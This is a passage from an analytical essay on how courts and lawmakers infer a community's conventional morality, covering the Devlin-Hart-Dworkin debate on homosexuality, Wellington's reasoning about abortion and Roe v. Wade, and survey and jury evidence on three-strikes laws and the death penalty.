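In 1965 Devlin made clear that he did not mean the definition. He claimed only that immorality, like subversion, can by its nature threaten a society, so neither can be put beyond the law's reach in advance. Bassham thinks Hart wins on this point, because Devlin still needed evidence of a real threat at some stage and never supplied it. Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, recalls that criminal law theorists in the mid-1960s generally thought Hart had clearly won, but that well over half the contributors to a 2013 journal issue on the debate thought Devlin had the stronger case.

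Defining a community by its shared morality would have been useless to an inquirer in any case. The inquirer would have to know the morality before identifying the members, and no member could dissent from it. The inquirer has to identify the community by some other criterion, such as residence or citizenship, and then see how far its members agree.

### Dworkin's four exclusions

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, replied to Devlin in 1966. He was willing to accept that a community's morality should count when it makes laws. As *objectivity in law and morality* (2014) explains, he objected to Devlin's idea of what counts as the community's morality. Dworkin asked whether the public had a moral position at all, while Hart had asked whether its position was a good one.

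He thought that people who claim to hold a moral position must be able to give reasons for it. Harvard Political Review's *Does Homophobia Count As Morality?* lists four kinds of reasons that he excluded: prejudice, bare emotional reaction, obviously false claims of fact, and repeating what others believe. For example, a clerk in 1959 might say that homosexuality is immoral, and an inquirer might keep asking him why.

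The clerk begins by saying that homosexuals are not real men. Dworkin would call this a prejudice because it treats a whole class of people as inferior regardless of what any of them has done. He held that "our conventions exclude" such considerations from moral judgment.

When the inquirer asks for another reason, the clerk says that the thought of homosexuality makes him sick. People may feel strongly about a moral position, but they expect the position to justify the feeling, and the clerk has offered only the feeling. His disgust is not a moral position, just as shuddering at spiders is a phobia rather than a moral objection to them.

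Next the clerk says that homosexuals are mostly child molesters. Harm to children is the right kind of reason, but the claim is false and the clerk has no evidence for it. Dworkin excluded claims so implausible that they fail the standards of evidence the speaker generally accepts and imposes on others. The clerk would not accuse a colleague of theft without evidence, so the inquirer may suspect that the clerk made up his mind first and looked for facts afterwards.

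The clerk then says that everybody knows homosexuality is wrong. Dworkin replies that nobody can make a position moral just by appealing to someone else's authority, except perhaps God's. The clerk needs to have reasons, though he may have learned them from his parents or his newspaper.

Finally he says that the Bible forbids homosexuality, and none of the four exclusions applies. The inquirer can still check whether he is sincere and consistent. Suppose he has not opened a Bible since school and doesn't object to adultery, which it also forbids. Unless he can explain the difference, scripture is probably not his reason. But if he goes to church every Sunday and condemns his adulterous friends just as firmly, he has a moral position, and even an atheist inquirer must record it as one.

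Devlin's test would have counted the clerk's vote after his first answer, if he was honest and calm. If all twelve jurors condemn homosexuality but only four pass the questioning, Devlin would report a unanimous moral judgment, while Dworkin would report that a third of the jury holds a moral position against it.

### Whose idea of a good reason?

Some limit on what can count as a moral view is hard to avoid. *Objectivity in Law and Morality* points out that nobody can have moral views about gold, or consider a storm irresponsible. An inquirer can apply Dworkin's limits without agreeing with anyone. The churchgoing clerk passes his test, and so would a clerk who believed that sex is only for having children, provided he also objected to contraception. The test mostly holds speakers to standards they already apply to other subjects.

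This defence is weakest in its exclusion of prejudice. Dworkin relied on what "our conventions" exclude, and his examples included contempt for Jews, black people, women and "effeminate men". If British conventions in 1959 did rule out contempt for homosexual men, the clerk broke a rule of his own community and the inquirer can fairly disqualify his answer. But perhaps they did not. Even Devlin, who wanted a milder law, called such men "addicts". If most people thought the contempt proper, the inquirer is excluding it by his own convention, and so using a critical morality to decide what the conventional one contains.

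False beliefs raise a similar problem. Many doctors in the 1950s regarded homosexuality as an illness. A clerk who repeated what his doctor had told him was mistaken, but he had not lowered his usual standards of evidence. Dworkin's exclusion should not apply to him, because it covers only claims the speaker ought to have doubted. A community's morality can therefore rest on honest mistakes, so the lawmaker still needs to ask Hart's questions about ignorance.

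A defender of Devlin would add that everyone runs out of reasons eventually. If asked why it is wrong to beat a dog, the clerk will say that it hurts, and if asked why that matters, he will probably think the question silly. Dworkin has a decent answer to this. The clerk is using a general principle, because he applies "it hurts" to horses, cats and children as well, whereas his nausea picks out only one kind of act. But plenty of people follow principles they could not state, just as they follow rules of grammar, so an interview that demands principles will partly measure how well people can put them into words. Dworkin's later work avoids some of this difficulty by looking for principles behind a community's institutions.

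An even-handed inquirer would also have to question tolerant people about their reasons. Someone who sees nothing wrong with homosexuality because all his friends say so is only repeating others, like the clerk, and has no moral position of his own. Excluding only the condemnations that fail this test would make the community look more tolerant than it was. If the inquirer applied the test to both sides, he might find that much of the public had no moral position on the subject, only feelings and borrowed opinions.

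It would be best to report both how many people condemn the conduct and how many do so for reasons they apply elsewhere. The first figure matters because blame and ostracism are just as real when the people behind them cannot explain themselves. Leaving those people out would give a poor account of how homosexual men lived in the 1950s. The second figure matters more to a lawmaker who wants to defer to the public's moral convictions, since it is hard to see why anyone should defer to a phobia. But relying on the second figure would still not have protected the men whom the law punished. Bassham objects that Dworkin's argument still permits a majority to enforce its genuine moral convictions, and the churchgoing clerk's conviction is genuine.

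### How long the consensus lasted

Parliament carried out the committee's main recommendation for England and Wales in the Sexual Offences Act 1967, eight years after Devlin's lecture. Devlin had called the clergy "the natural guardians of public morals". Lee records that Geoffrey Fisher, the Archbishop of Canterbury in 1957, supported the reform, as did his successor, Michael Ramsey, when it became law. The Act is weak evidence that people had stopped thinking homosexuality was wrong, because the committee had taken care to say that it did not condone immorality, and an archbishop could vote to legalise something he still considered a sin.

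Later surveys included direct questions about wrongness. In 1983, sixteen years after the Act, 50 per cent of respondents to the British Social Attitudes survey said that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "always wrong". The share rose to 64 per cent in 1987, during the AIDS epidemic, and fell to 9 per cent by 2022, when 67 per cent answered "not wrong at all".

Judging by these figures, Devlin was probably right that most people in 1959 condemned homosexuality, but his unanimous jury is hard to believe in. In 1987, when the survey recorded the most condemnation, 11 per cent of respondents still saw nothing wrong with homosexuality. About three in four juries drawn at random from such a public would have included at least one person who held that view.

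Devlin expected tolerance to change and warned lawmakers about it. But he supposed that moral standards themselves do not shift, and that people only become more or less willing to tolerate departures from them. The survey asked what people thought was wrong, not what they would tolerate, and within two generations of his lecture most of them had abandoned the standard altogether. In 2013 Parliament opened marriage, Devlin's own example of an institution built into the structure of society, to same-sex couples in England and Wales.

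## Abortion in 1973: inferring principles from shared judgments

In January 1973 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Roe v. Wade* on a Texas law that made it a crime to procure an abortion except to save the mother's life. The Court struck down the law because it violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which says that no state may deprive a person of liberty without due process of law. Until about the end of the third month, a woman and her doctor could decide on an abortion without interference from the state. After that the state could regulate abortion to protect her health. Once the fetus could survive outside the womb, the state could forbid abortion unless the woman's life or health was at risk.

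The Fourteenth Amendment does not mention abortion, so the judges needed some way to decide what "liberty" covered. Wellington, a law professor at Yale, took up the problem that December, in the same article as the murderer and the life insurance. He thought judges should look to conventional morality in both cases. Unlike a moral philosopher, who may defend a view that nobody else shares, a court has to assert "ours". Judges should therefore begin from their society's principles, much as they begin from the text when they interpret a contract, and in cases like *Roe* they have no authority to go beyond those principles.

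Wellington thought people could reason about public morality, which Devlin had considered largely a matter of feeling. Wellington started from judgments about particular cases that he believed nearly everyone shared, asked what principles would explain them, and applied those principles to disputed cases. If this works, an inquirer can learn what a community's morality implies about a question its members have not agreed on.

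### The method of philosophy

Wellington said that the way to learn a society's morality is to live in it, read and experience widely, and reflect on situations that seem to involve moral obligations. He called this the method of philosophy. He thought it suited judges better than legislators because interest groups put less pressure on judges, and because voters who have just heard about a brutal murder may demand a response that conflicts with their own ideals.

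Wellington conceded that giving the job to an institute of behavioural scientists might be reasonable in a country with unlimited money, talent and time. But he thought it much harder to discover a moral principle, and its weight against other principles, than to predict an election winner. He thought no simple question would get a meaningful answer. Learned Hand had wished for a Gallup poll when he had to judge Louis Repouille, but Wellington would probably not have trusted one.

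He also thought such research was usually unnecessary, and quoted the philosopher Stanley Cavell on language. Native speakers of English do not generally need evidence about what people say in English, because they are the source of that evidence, which linguists use to write grammars. A speaker who is unsure about a phrase can check with another speaker, which Cavell called a good policy but "not a methodological necessity". By analogy, someone who grew up in a society can usually tell what its members regard as wrong without surveying them.

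The analogy is convincing for easy cases. No American judge needs a survey to learn that Americans condemn murder for money. But native speakers seldom disagree about whether a sentence is English, and when they do, it may be because they speak different dialects. All nine justices who decided *Roe* were men, and people fluent in their own group's morality may not notice where other groups' moralities differ. Wellington saw the difficulty and joked that the country was "a sometimes United Subcultures of America". He replied that groups can pursue different policies while sharing a basic morality, and that normal adults at least know when conduct raises a serious moral question. The second claim is easier to believe but much weaker, because people who agree that abortion raises a serious moral question may still disagree about how to answer it.

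Judges also have a motive for error that speakers judging grammar lack, because a judge may badly want one side to win. Wellington thought the main difficulty was separating moral principles from the prejudices of the day, and he saw no reason to think scientists would do this better than anyone else. This is a fair point about scientists' own opinions, but a survey doesn't have to rely on them, since pollsters have to report the answers they get even if they dislike abortion.

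To protect against prejudice, Wellington relied on the slowness of the common law, the body of rules that judges develop from case to case. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued that older decisions about unpublished writings really protected an "inviolate personality", and that the same principle should stop newspapers from printing gossip. Wellington thought they had moved too fast and had perhaps mistaken cultivated taste for moral obligation. In 1902 a New York court was too cautious. A company had advertised flour with a photograph of Abigail Roberson without asking her, and the court refused her any remedy. Wellington would have let her win on narrow grounds, because the company had taken something it could have paid her for and the law already had rules against unjust enrichment. Judges who tie each new principle closely to existing rules give passing enthusiasms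 time to fade. But old rules may contain old prejudices, which this procedure would preserve.

Wellington also counted statutes as evidence of conventional morality, though weak evidence. Connecticut banned the use of contraceptives, even by married couples, in 1879, and the ban was still in force in 1965. He thought this showed that an organised group had once persuaded the legislature and that no other group had managed to get it repealed.

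### From a gall bladder to a violinist

Wellington began his argument about abortion by imagining a silly law in which a state, to preserve gall bladders, makes it a crime to remove one except to save the patient's life. A man with a painful gall bladder would object that he has a right to decide what happens in and to his own body. Most people recognise this principle, at least with qualifications, and a woman who wants to end a pregnancy appeals to the same one.

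The principle gives the man a right to be rid of the organ, but no right to have it destroyed afterwards. If doctors could move a twelve-week fetus to a surrogate womb as safely as a baby can be born, the woman could insist on its removal but not on its death. Wellington thought this helped make sense of the Court's unexplained decision to allow abortion bans once a fetus can survive outside the womb.

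Opponents of abortion will say that a fetus, unlike a gall bladder, is a person. Wellington argued that this does not settle the matter, using an example that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson published in 1971. You wake up in a hospital bed, connected to an unconscious violinist with a fatal kidney ailment. Music lovers have kidnapped you because only your blood type can help him. He will recover if you stay connected for nine months, but die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson thought you had no duty to stay, and Wellington believed that no other answer fitted Americans' attitudes and practices. He could not see how the case differed from a pregnancy resulting from rape, so he concluded that a woman pregnant by rape may have an abortion even if a fetus is a person.

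He then varied the example to find the limits of the principle. If the violinist needed you for only nine minutes, your right to control your body would count for much less, which is also why a state may require vaccination. If you had agreed to the arrangement, your position would be very different. A woman who becomes pregnant after consensual sex is between agreeing and not agreeing, because contraception can fail and people do not choose sex as freely as they choose to go to the opera.

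A critic of abortion can reject the violinist analogy. If you disconnect yourself, the violinist dies of his kidney disease, whereas most abortions kill a healthy fetus. The critic may add that parents owe their children care that nobody owes a stranger, even if the parents never agreed to provide it. Wellington was sure that some people would reject even his conclusion about rape. Unless such people are few, this concession damages his argument, which relies on shared attitudes, and he did not estimate their number.

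### The incubator and the twins

Wellington next concluded that most Americans see a fetus as having less of a right to life than an infant. When a pregnancy threatens a woman's life, most Americans accept the death of the fetus to save her, and even the Texas law allowed it. Wellington asked readers to imagine that doctors have removed the fetus and put it in an incubator, where it is likely to live. Two days later the mother needs a small blood transfusion. Only the infant's blood matches hers, and taking it would kill the infant. He did not think Americans were prepared to kill the infant to save the mother.

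The two cases differ in too many ways to support this conclusion. The fetus endangers the mother by being inside her, while the infant threatens no one and the doctors would be using its blood. Someone who thought a fetus had the same right to life as an infant could still judge the cases differently, just as people judge killing in self-defence differently from killing a bystander for his organs.

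Wellington had better evidence in his observation that nobody is surprised to meet a person who favours aborting a badly deformed fetus but opposes killing a deformed infant, while someone with the opposite views would bewilder us. The disability is the same in both cases, so the difference in our reactions suggests that people generally value infants more than fetuses. A critic who condemns abortion and infanticide equally can admit that other people think this way. The critic would be disagreeing with the community's morality, which Wellington was only trying to describe.

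The last step compares identical twins, Mary and Jane. Mary became pregnant on her honeymoon and took thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Jane is pregnant because a man raped her. Wellington had already argued that Jane may have an abortion. He thought it would be unfair to refuse one to Mary, given that people value fetuses less than infants, and value a gravely defective fetus less than a healthy one. Carrying the fetus to term will also cause Mary more distress than a healthy pregnancy would. Mary consented to sex knowing there was some chance of a grave defect, but in his view she did not assume that risk. He admitted he was arguing here "from a conclusion".

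This step is the easiest to reject. Jane's excuse is that she never consented, but Mary did. Mary's case therefore depends on the claim that a disabled fetus has lower value, which Wellington traced to a widely held preference for healthy children. But people can want a healthy child without thinking a disabled one less worthy of protection. If they do think that, their view may be a prejudice of the kind that Wellington's method is supposed to screen out and that Dworkin would have refused to count as a moral position. The judges in Repouille's case faced the same problem.

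### Where the agreement runs out

Wellington compared his results with the Model Penal Code, a set of criminal laws proposed by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Both allowed abortion after rape, to save the mother's life, and for grave defects in the fetus. The Code alone also allowed it where pregnancy would gravely impair the mother's physical or mental health. Wellington favored this exception himself, but he did not see how commonly held attitudes implied that "a healthy fetus is less important than a sick mother". In his view, a legislature could add the exception, but a court had no mandate to. He therefore thought *Roe* partly right but much too broad.

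He deserves credit for stopping short of the answer he wanted. A sceptic who says that judges find only their own opinions in conventional morality has to explain why he did not. But he used the Institute's work rather oddly, treating it as a check on his reasoning where it agreed with him and as insufficient where it disagreed.

He also seems to have been wrong about the public. The General Social Survey, a national poll that began in 1972, includes questions about whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion in various circumstances. In 1973 about nine in ten respondents said yes if the pregnancy seriously endangered her health, and about eight in ten said yes in cases of rape or serious defect. The health exception, for which Wellington could find no support, was therefore more popular than two of the exceptions he accepted. These results do not quite refute him, because the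 questions were about law rather than morality and some respondents may have counted a danger to life as a serious danger to health. Still, by asking the public a simple question, behavioural scientists would have been able to tell him something he did not learn from reflection.

### Several principles for one set of verdicts

An inquirer can explain people's agreement about cases in more than one way. Most opponents of abortion make an exception when the mother's life is in danger. Wellington inferred that they give a fetus a weaker right to life than an infant. Dworkin later inferred that few of them believe a fetus has a right to life. According to The New Republic's *A Womb with a View*, he thought almost everyone who opposes abortion has a "detached" objection, that abortion disregards the intrinsic value of human life. Someone with this objection can allow exceptions that would be hard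 to justify if the fetus had a right not to be killed.

On Dworkin's account, both sides share a principle, which The New York Review of Books describes as the intrinsic value or sacredness of human life. Conservatives mostly think that respect for this value rules abortion out. Liberals think the mother's life also has this value, and that respect for it sometimes counts in favour of abortion. If so, Americans agree on a principle but disagree about nearly every case. An opponent of abortion who sincerely says that a fetus has a right to life must, on this view, have misdescribed his own conviction. That is possible, but an inquirer should want more evidence for it than the fact that the theory explains the exceptions neatly.

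### Principles behind institutions

Dworkin had proposed a different source for the community's morality in "Hard Cases" (1975). He imagined a judge of superhuman ability, Hercules, deciding a case that no existing rule clearly settles. Hercules looks for the set of principles that best justifies the community's constitution, statutes and past decisions as a whole. Dworkin treated the political morality that these institutions presuppose as the community's morality for legal purposes. That morality may conflict with popular opinion, and Murphy's *Liberalism and Judicial Authority* (1982) explains that Hercules must then oppose the popular view.

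Suppose a state has never made a parent give blood or a kidney to a dying child, and its courts let patients refuse any operation. Hercules might conclude that the state is committed to a strong principle of control over one's own body. If 60 per cent of its voters want to ban abortion after rape, he could tell them that the ban contradicts a principle they rely on in the rest of their law. Hercules takes legal rules as the main evidence, whereas Wellington would have asked what people's attitudes were and used the rules to filter out prejudice.

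Relying on institutions has advantages. They last longer than moods, and a law that has been in force for decades has been applied to more cases than any philosopher would think of. But people can be committed to a conclusion they don't believe. Those who believe that everyone controls their own body, and who have never noticed that this bears on abortion, may give up the principle when someone points it out. Hercules finds what the community ought to think to be consistent with its institutions, which is useful to know but closer to criticism of its conventional morality than to a description of it.

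Hercules also has to use his own judgment about which principles the institutions presuppose. The same state probably has an old statute against abortion, and he must decide whether to fit his theory to it or treat it as a mistake. In Dworkin's example of human dignity, a judge who does not value dignity can still recognise it in earlier decisions by taking the point of view of people who do. For a judge who does value it, Dworkin thought, personal convictions become the most reliable guide to what the institutions require. Hart, whom Murphy quotes, suspected that this merely gave the judge's own views "a spurious objectivity". Murphy thought the criticism had some merit but undervalued Dworkin's account of how judges come to understand the law. Murphy's own objection was that a judge can be perfectly consistent without persuading anybody, and that in a democracy judges must try to convince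 the public that their principles belong to a shared tradition.

### Two accepted premises and a rejected conclusion

Both approaches assume that a community's principles and verdicts can be made to fit together, but these may not fit even if every member is consistent. Suppose the public consists of three equal groups, and that nobody has any reason to condemn all abortions other than the two premises in the table.

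| Group | Does a fetus have an infant's right to life? | Does such a right always prevail? | Is abortion therefore always wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, by two to one | Yes, by two to one | No, by two to one |

Group A opposes all abortion. Group B thinks that a fetus has the same right to life as an infant, but that this right sometimes gives way, as in the case of the violinist. Group C thinks that a right to life always prevails, but that a fetus does not have the same right as an infant. Each group's view is consistent. Yet one majority (A and B) accepts that a fetus has an infant's right to life, another (A and C) accepts that such a right always prevails, and a third (B and C) rejects the conclusion that abortion is always wrong. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

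An inquirer who asked about principles would report that this community is committed to condemning every abortion, even though its members reject that position by two to one when asked for verdicts. A law that allowed abortion to save the mother's life would pass with the votes of groups B and C, who would support it for opposite reasons. Wellington could not infer from such a law that most people think a fetus has a weaker right to life, because two thirds of this public do not think so.

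Long arguments make the problem worse. Suppose an argument like Wellington's has seven steps and 90 per cent of people accept each one. If the same 10 per cent reject every step, 90 per cent accept the whole argument. If people's opinions on the steps are independent of one another, only 48 per cent do. If a different 10 per cent reject each step, only 30 per cent do. So Wellington could have been right that each attitude was "quite generally held" and still have reached a conclusion that most people would reject.

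One remedy is to use only premises that practically everyone accepts. This would protect the inference but probably leave too few premises to reason from in a dispute like the one over abortion. Another is to follow the majority on the premises and treat the majority's verdict as an error, as a court might to keep its decisions consistent. This is the worse choice for someone trying to describe a conventional morality, because it attributes to the community a condemnation that only group A would ever express in blame or punishment. Here the inquirer should report the disagreement, since the community has no single view.

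### Protecting minorities with the majority's values

John Hart Ely, a constitutional scholar, thought judges should not appeal to conventional morality at all. If the aim is to make laws reflect popular values, he argued, an elected legislature can do that better. If the aim is to protect minorities, it makes no sense to use the majority's value judgments to protect people from those same judgments. Ely wanted courts to police the political process instead, stepping in when those in power stop their opponents from competing fairly or when representatives disadvantage a minority out of hostility or prejudice.

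Wellington replied in *The Nature of Judicial Review* (1982) that communities, like individuals, often violate principles they usually follow. A man who believes in fair trials may call for a hanging when his neighbour is the victim of a crime. It is coherent for a judge to restrain him by appealing to the man's own usual values. Wellington added that judges who followed Ely's approach would have to make value judgments too. For example, they cannot protect political speech without deciding how much weight to give a politician's reputation.

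The reply works when the majority makes an unprincipled exception to a general principle it holds, but not when the principle itself excludes the minority. Most white voters in a segregated town may have believed, even when calm, that equality was for white people. If so, a judge could not have protected their black neighbours by appealing to that majority's morality, and would have needed to appeal to a wider community's morality or to a critical morality. It is also hard to say whom Ely's argument would protect in the case of abortion. Ely, who criticised *Roe* in 1973, remarked that women might count as a minority compared with men, but not compared with the unborn.

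### Choosing the level of abstraction

Wojciech Sadurski, a legal philosopher, objected in the 1980s that Wellington's method lets judges choose how abstractly to describe a community's beliefs. In surveys, people often accept a broad principle but reject what follows from it in a specific case. A judge can then cite the principle to strike down a law, or their judgment about the specific case to uphold it, and honestly claim to follow conventional morality either way.

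This objection applies to Wellington's own argument at the point where he stopped. In Mary's case, he reasoned from a general principle about control over one's body and from the idea that she had not assumed the risk of a grave defect. He could have reasoned the same way about a woman whose pregnancy threatens to ruin her health. Her burden is heavier than that of the person connected to the violinist, and she no more assumed the risk of grave illness than Mary assumed the risk of a grave defect. Instead, he asked the narrower question of whether people think a healthy fetus less important than a sick mother, and found no agreement. His method did not require him to ask the narrower question, though his preference did not lead him to it either, since he favored the opposite result.

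A defender could answer that existing law limits the choice, because a judge must tie any new principle to old rules. But judges can also describe old rules at different levels of generality. Warren and Brandeis read the cases on unpublished writings as protecting personality, while the court that ruled against Abigail Roberson read them as protecting property.

The inquirer can better answer this objection by testing a principle against cases that might count against it. Wellington did this when he shortened the violinist's treatment to nine minutes and found that the right to control one's body had to yield. An inquirer who does this openly, with cases that opponents have helped to choose, has much less room to pick a convenient principle. Some room remains, because the inquirer can excuse almost any exception by calling the principle "qualified by context." But the objection applies to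 everyone who describes a shared morality, including a judge who relies only on narrow verdicts, since someone has to decide how narrow those verdicts should be.

### Public reaction as a test

By 1982 Wellington preferred the term "moral ideals" to "conventional morality" because it shifted the emphasis slightly from obligation to aspiration. The change probably makes Sadurski's problem worse, since people tend to state their ideals in very general terms.

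He also suggested that judges might discover they had misread the community by watching whether protest against a decision dies down, as it does after a right one. The Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools met years of resistance, but by 1982 few people would publicly defend segregation by the government. *Roe* was still an issue in election campaigns, and people were still proposing constitutional amendments about it. The Court had since allowed governments to refuse to pay for most poor women's abortions. Wellington argued that only moral disapproval could explain these refusals, because childbirth generally costs the government more than abortion does. By upholding them, the Court had implied that it had misread the community's ideals in *Roe*, and he called the decision "a shaky precedent".

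A judge can at least fail this test. But protest depends on organisation as well as numbers, and Wellington had distrusted legislatures for that reason. He also admitted that a ruling can change the ideals it describes. If people came to reject segregation partly because the Court condemned it, their later agreement does not show that the Court had judged their ideals correctly in 1954.

When the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, it relied on the Constitution's text and the country's legal history, and said that the public's reaction should not affect its decision. Protests followed, and within weeks voters in Kansas, a conservative state, rejected an amendment that would have removed the right to abortion from the state constitution. If lasting resistance shows that a court has misread its community, *Roe* was a mistake, and perhaps the decision that overruled it was too. Both could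 be mistakes if most Americans accept a position somewhere between the two, as Wellington's list of exceptions is.

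## Punishment: general opinions and verdicts on particular cases

Sadurski objected to Wellington that people accept broad principles in surveys and then reject what follows from them. In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, the political scientists Prothro and Grigg (1960) had measured how far this can go. They were testing a claim then common among political theorists, that a democracy cannot exist unless nearly all its citizens agree on its basic principles. They drew a random sample of one per cent of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Both are university towns, so the sample contained unusually many educated people, which should have made agreement easier to find.

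Interviewers asked whether people agreed with five general statements, such as "Public officials should be chosen by majority vote" and "The minority should be free to criticize majority decisions." Agreement ranged from 94.7 to 98.0 per cent. They also asked about ten applications of these principles, including whether a Communist should be allowed to make a speech in the city, whether white people should let a legally elected black mayor take office, and whether only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on a project that taxes will pay for.

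Agreement did not reach 90 per cent on any of the ten questions. On six of them, opinion in both towns was closer to an even split than to unanimity. Majorities in Ann Arbor contradicted the general principles on four questions, and majorities in Tallahassee did so on six. Highly educated voters contradicted the principles less often, but about three quarters of them in Ann Arbor and four fifths in Tallahassee would still have kept non-taxpayers out of the referendum.

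Prothro and Grigg thought the contradiction in that last case practically self-evident: if every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, then citizens who pay no tax should have a vote. A respondent could answer that the principle was only a good general rule, and that nobody had asked about exceptions. This is a reasonable defence of the taxpayer answer, although it means the 98 per cent were agreeing to something rather vague. It works less well for race. A voter who says that every citizen should have an equal chance, but would keep a black citizen off the ballot, either has not noticed the conflict or does not mean every citizen.

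In Tallahassee, 42 per cent of respondents said that a black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a black candidate had campaigned actively a few months earlier, and white residents had made no effort to obstruct the campaign. Prothro and Grigg attributed this to apathy and thought that local leaders could have stirred people to act, as had happened over school desegregation in Little Rock. On Hart's account of rules, the lack of pressure is some evidence that the 42 per cent were expressing a preference rather than a standard they were ready to enforce. But white residents could have shown disapproval in many ways short of obstructing a campaign.

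### Three strikes in Ohio

Criminal punishment is a good test of the same gap because legislatures enact general policies that courts must then apply to particular people. In the 1990s many American states passed "three strikes" laws, which impose a very long sentence, often life, on anyone convicted of a third serious crime. In 1995, when Ohio was considering one, Applegate, Cullen and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 400 residents of Hamilton County, which includes Cincinnati, and received 237 replies (*Assessing Public Support for Three-Strikes-and-You're-Out Laws*, 1996).

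Researchers asked respondents first about three-strikes laws in general and then about particular offenders whom the laws would cover. Support for the laws was high, but it fell a long way when respondents judged a particular offender. *Crime, Punishment and Public Opinion*, a summary of such research by the Sentencing Project, which campaigns against heavy use of prison, reports that 88 per cent of respondents strongly or moderately supported three-strikes laws, but only a small minority thought life imprisonment right for the offender described. It also reports that 95 per cent favoured allowing exceptions in at least one kind of case.

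A single county and a 59 per cent response rate are a poor basis for estimating how many Americans supported these laws. They matter less for the gap between general opinions and verdicts on particular cases, since the same people gave both sets of answers. By simple arithmetic, at least 83 per cent of respondents must have both supported the law and wanted exceptions to it. These views were consistent, because they supported a flexible law for the worst repeat offenders, as Applegate and colleagues concluded. A politician who saw only the 88 per cent figure could have mistaken this for support for a mandatory law covering all repeat offenders.

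The residents of Hamilton County were severe in principle but lenient towards particular offenders, while voters in Ann Arbor and Tallahassee were generous in principle but grudging about particular speakers and candidates. An inquirer therefore can't adjust for this difference by assuming that people are always harsher, or always kinder, in particular cases than their general opinions suggest.

One likely explanation is that people answer a general question with their own example in mind. Someone who hears "third felony" probably thinks of a violent man, but the law in the survey also covered burglary and attempted burglary. Likewise, someone who agrees that minorities may criticise the majority probably doesn't picture an admitted Communist giving a speech. If this is right, people's general answers are also verdicts on particular cases, but the inquirer doesn't know which ones.

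### Marshall's informed citizen

The US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", and since 1958 the Supreme Court has interpreted this phrase according to society's "evolving standards of decency". So the justices, like Hand in *Repouille*, have to find out what those standards are. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), they voted five to four to strike down the death penalty as the states then administered it. Most of the majority objected to how haphazardly courts chose who would die, and only William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall thought the punishment unconstitutional in every case.

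A Gallup poll in March 1972 found that 50 per cent of Americans favoured the death penalty for murder and 41 per cent opposed it, which gave little sign that the penalty shocked them. Marshall replied that such polls measure the wrong thing. He thought the proper test was whether people "fully informed as to the purposes of the penalty and its liabilities" would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". In his view, Americans knew very little about capital punishment. He believed that the average citizen would reject it after learning that it deters murder no better than life imprisonment, costs more, and falls mostly on the poor and on minorities, and that courts sometimes condemn the innocent.

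Marshall saw that these facts might persuade people that the death penalty is unwise without persuading them that it is immoral, because some people want murderers to die whether or not it does any good. He answered that he could not believe Americans would "knowingly support purposeless vengeance". This is the weakest step in his argument, because until then he had been predicting what the public would think with better information, and here he rules out one of the things it might think. Someone could know all the facts, still believe that a murderer deserves to die, and deny that giving people what they deserve is purposeless. Marshall may have been right to reject that view, but in doing so he was using a critical morality.

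### Statutes and juries in 1976

Support for the death penalty rose after *Furman*, reaching 57 per cent in November 1972 and 66 per cent by April 1976, according to Gallup. At least 35 states passed new death penalty laws, and Californians voted by about two to one to restore capital punishment. In *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), the Court upheld Georgia's new statute by seven votes to two.

In the controlling opinion, Justices Stewart, Powell and Stevens inferred the community's standards from what legislatures and juries had done. Their main evidence was the new statutes. They also called the jury "a significant and reliable objective index of contemporary values", and noted that by March 1976 more than 460 people were under sentence of death. Juries still chose death in only a small share of murder cases, but the justices thought this might reflect a humane wish to reserve the penalty for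 the most extreme cases.

Statutes and jury verdicts are public and easy to check, unlike the opinion of Marshall's informed citizen. Wellington's doubts about statutes concerned an old law, and they apply less to dozens of new ones passed in four years. Still, legislators who respond to polls are likely to enact the general opinion, which Applegate and colleagues later found to be vague. Jury verdicts, by contrast, concern particular offenders. Jurors have heard the evidence for days, and someone may die because of what they decide.

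But courts do not choose these jurors at random. Under *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), prosecutors may not remove people from a capital jury merely for having scruples about the death penalty, but they may remove anyone who would never vote for it. The Court said in that case that a capital jury's task is to "express the conscience of the community". A jury without the community's firmest opponents of the death penalty expresses only part of that conscience. It has the same flaw as Devlin's jury of right-minded people, though to a much smaller degree.

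The Court decided *Woodson v. North Carolina* on the same day as *Gregg*, and in that case the evidence from statutes conflicted with the evidence from jury verdicts. North Carolina had responded to *Furman* by making death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder, and several other states had also passed mandatory death penalty laws. The same three justices found that such laws violated contemporary standards. They relied on the long history of American jurors refusing to convict plainly guilty people who faced a mandatory death sentence, until legislatures let jurors choose the sentence. They saw the recent statutes as attempts to comply with *Furman*. They therefore gave the verdicts more weight than the statutes, which seems the better choice, since the jurors had shown what they thought of the general rule when they had to apply it.

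### Experiments on Marshall's claim

In his *Gregg* dissent, Marshall admitted that the new statutes were relevant to whether Americans found the death penalty morally acceptable, but insisted that the public was still uninformed. He cited a new experiment by Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar, who had asked residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, for their opinions, given them essays to read, and asked again. Support fell among people who read about the death penalty's practical effects, such as the evidence on deterrence. Essays on its humanitarian side made little difference. People who wanted retribution were harder to persuade, as Marshall had feared.

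In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, descriptions of the same two studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Students on each side thought the study they agreed with was better done, and by their own report the two sides ended up further apart. Giving a divided community the same information does not necessarily bring it to a common view.

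The criminologist Robert Bohm tested the effect of much more information, a whole university course on capital punishment. Support for the death penalty fell during the course. But when Bohm and two colleagues went back to former students two or three years later, in a study published in 1993, opinions had returned nearly to where they started. A defender of Marshall could say that the students had forgotten what they learned and were uninformed again. Even if so, it is hard to see how the informed view was ever the community's, because most people never take the course and those who do don't seem to keep the opinion.

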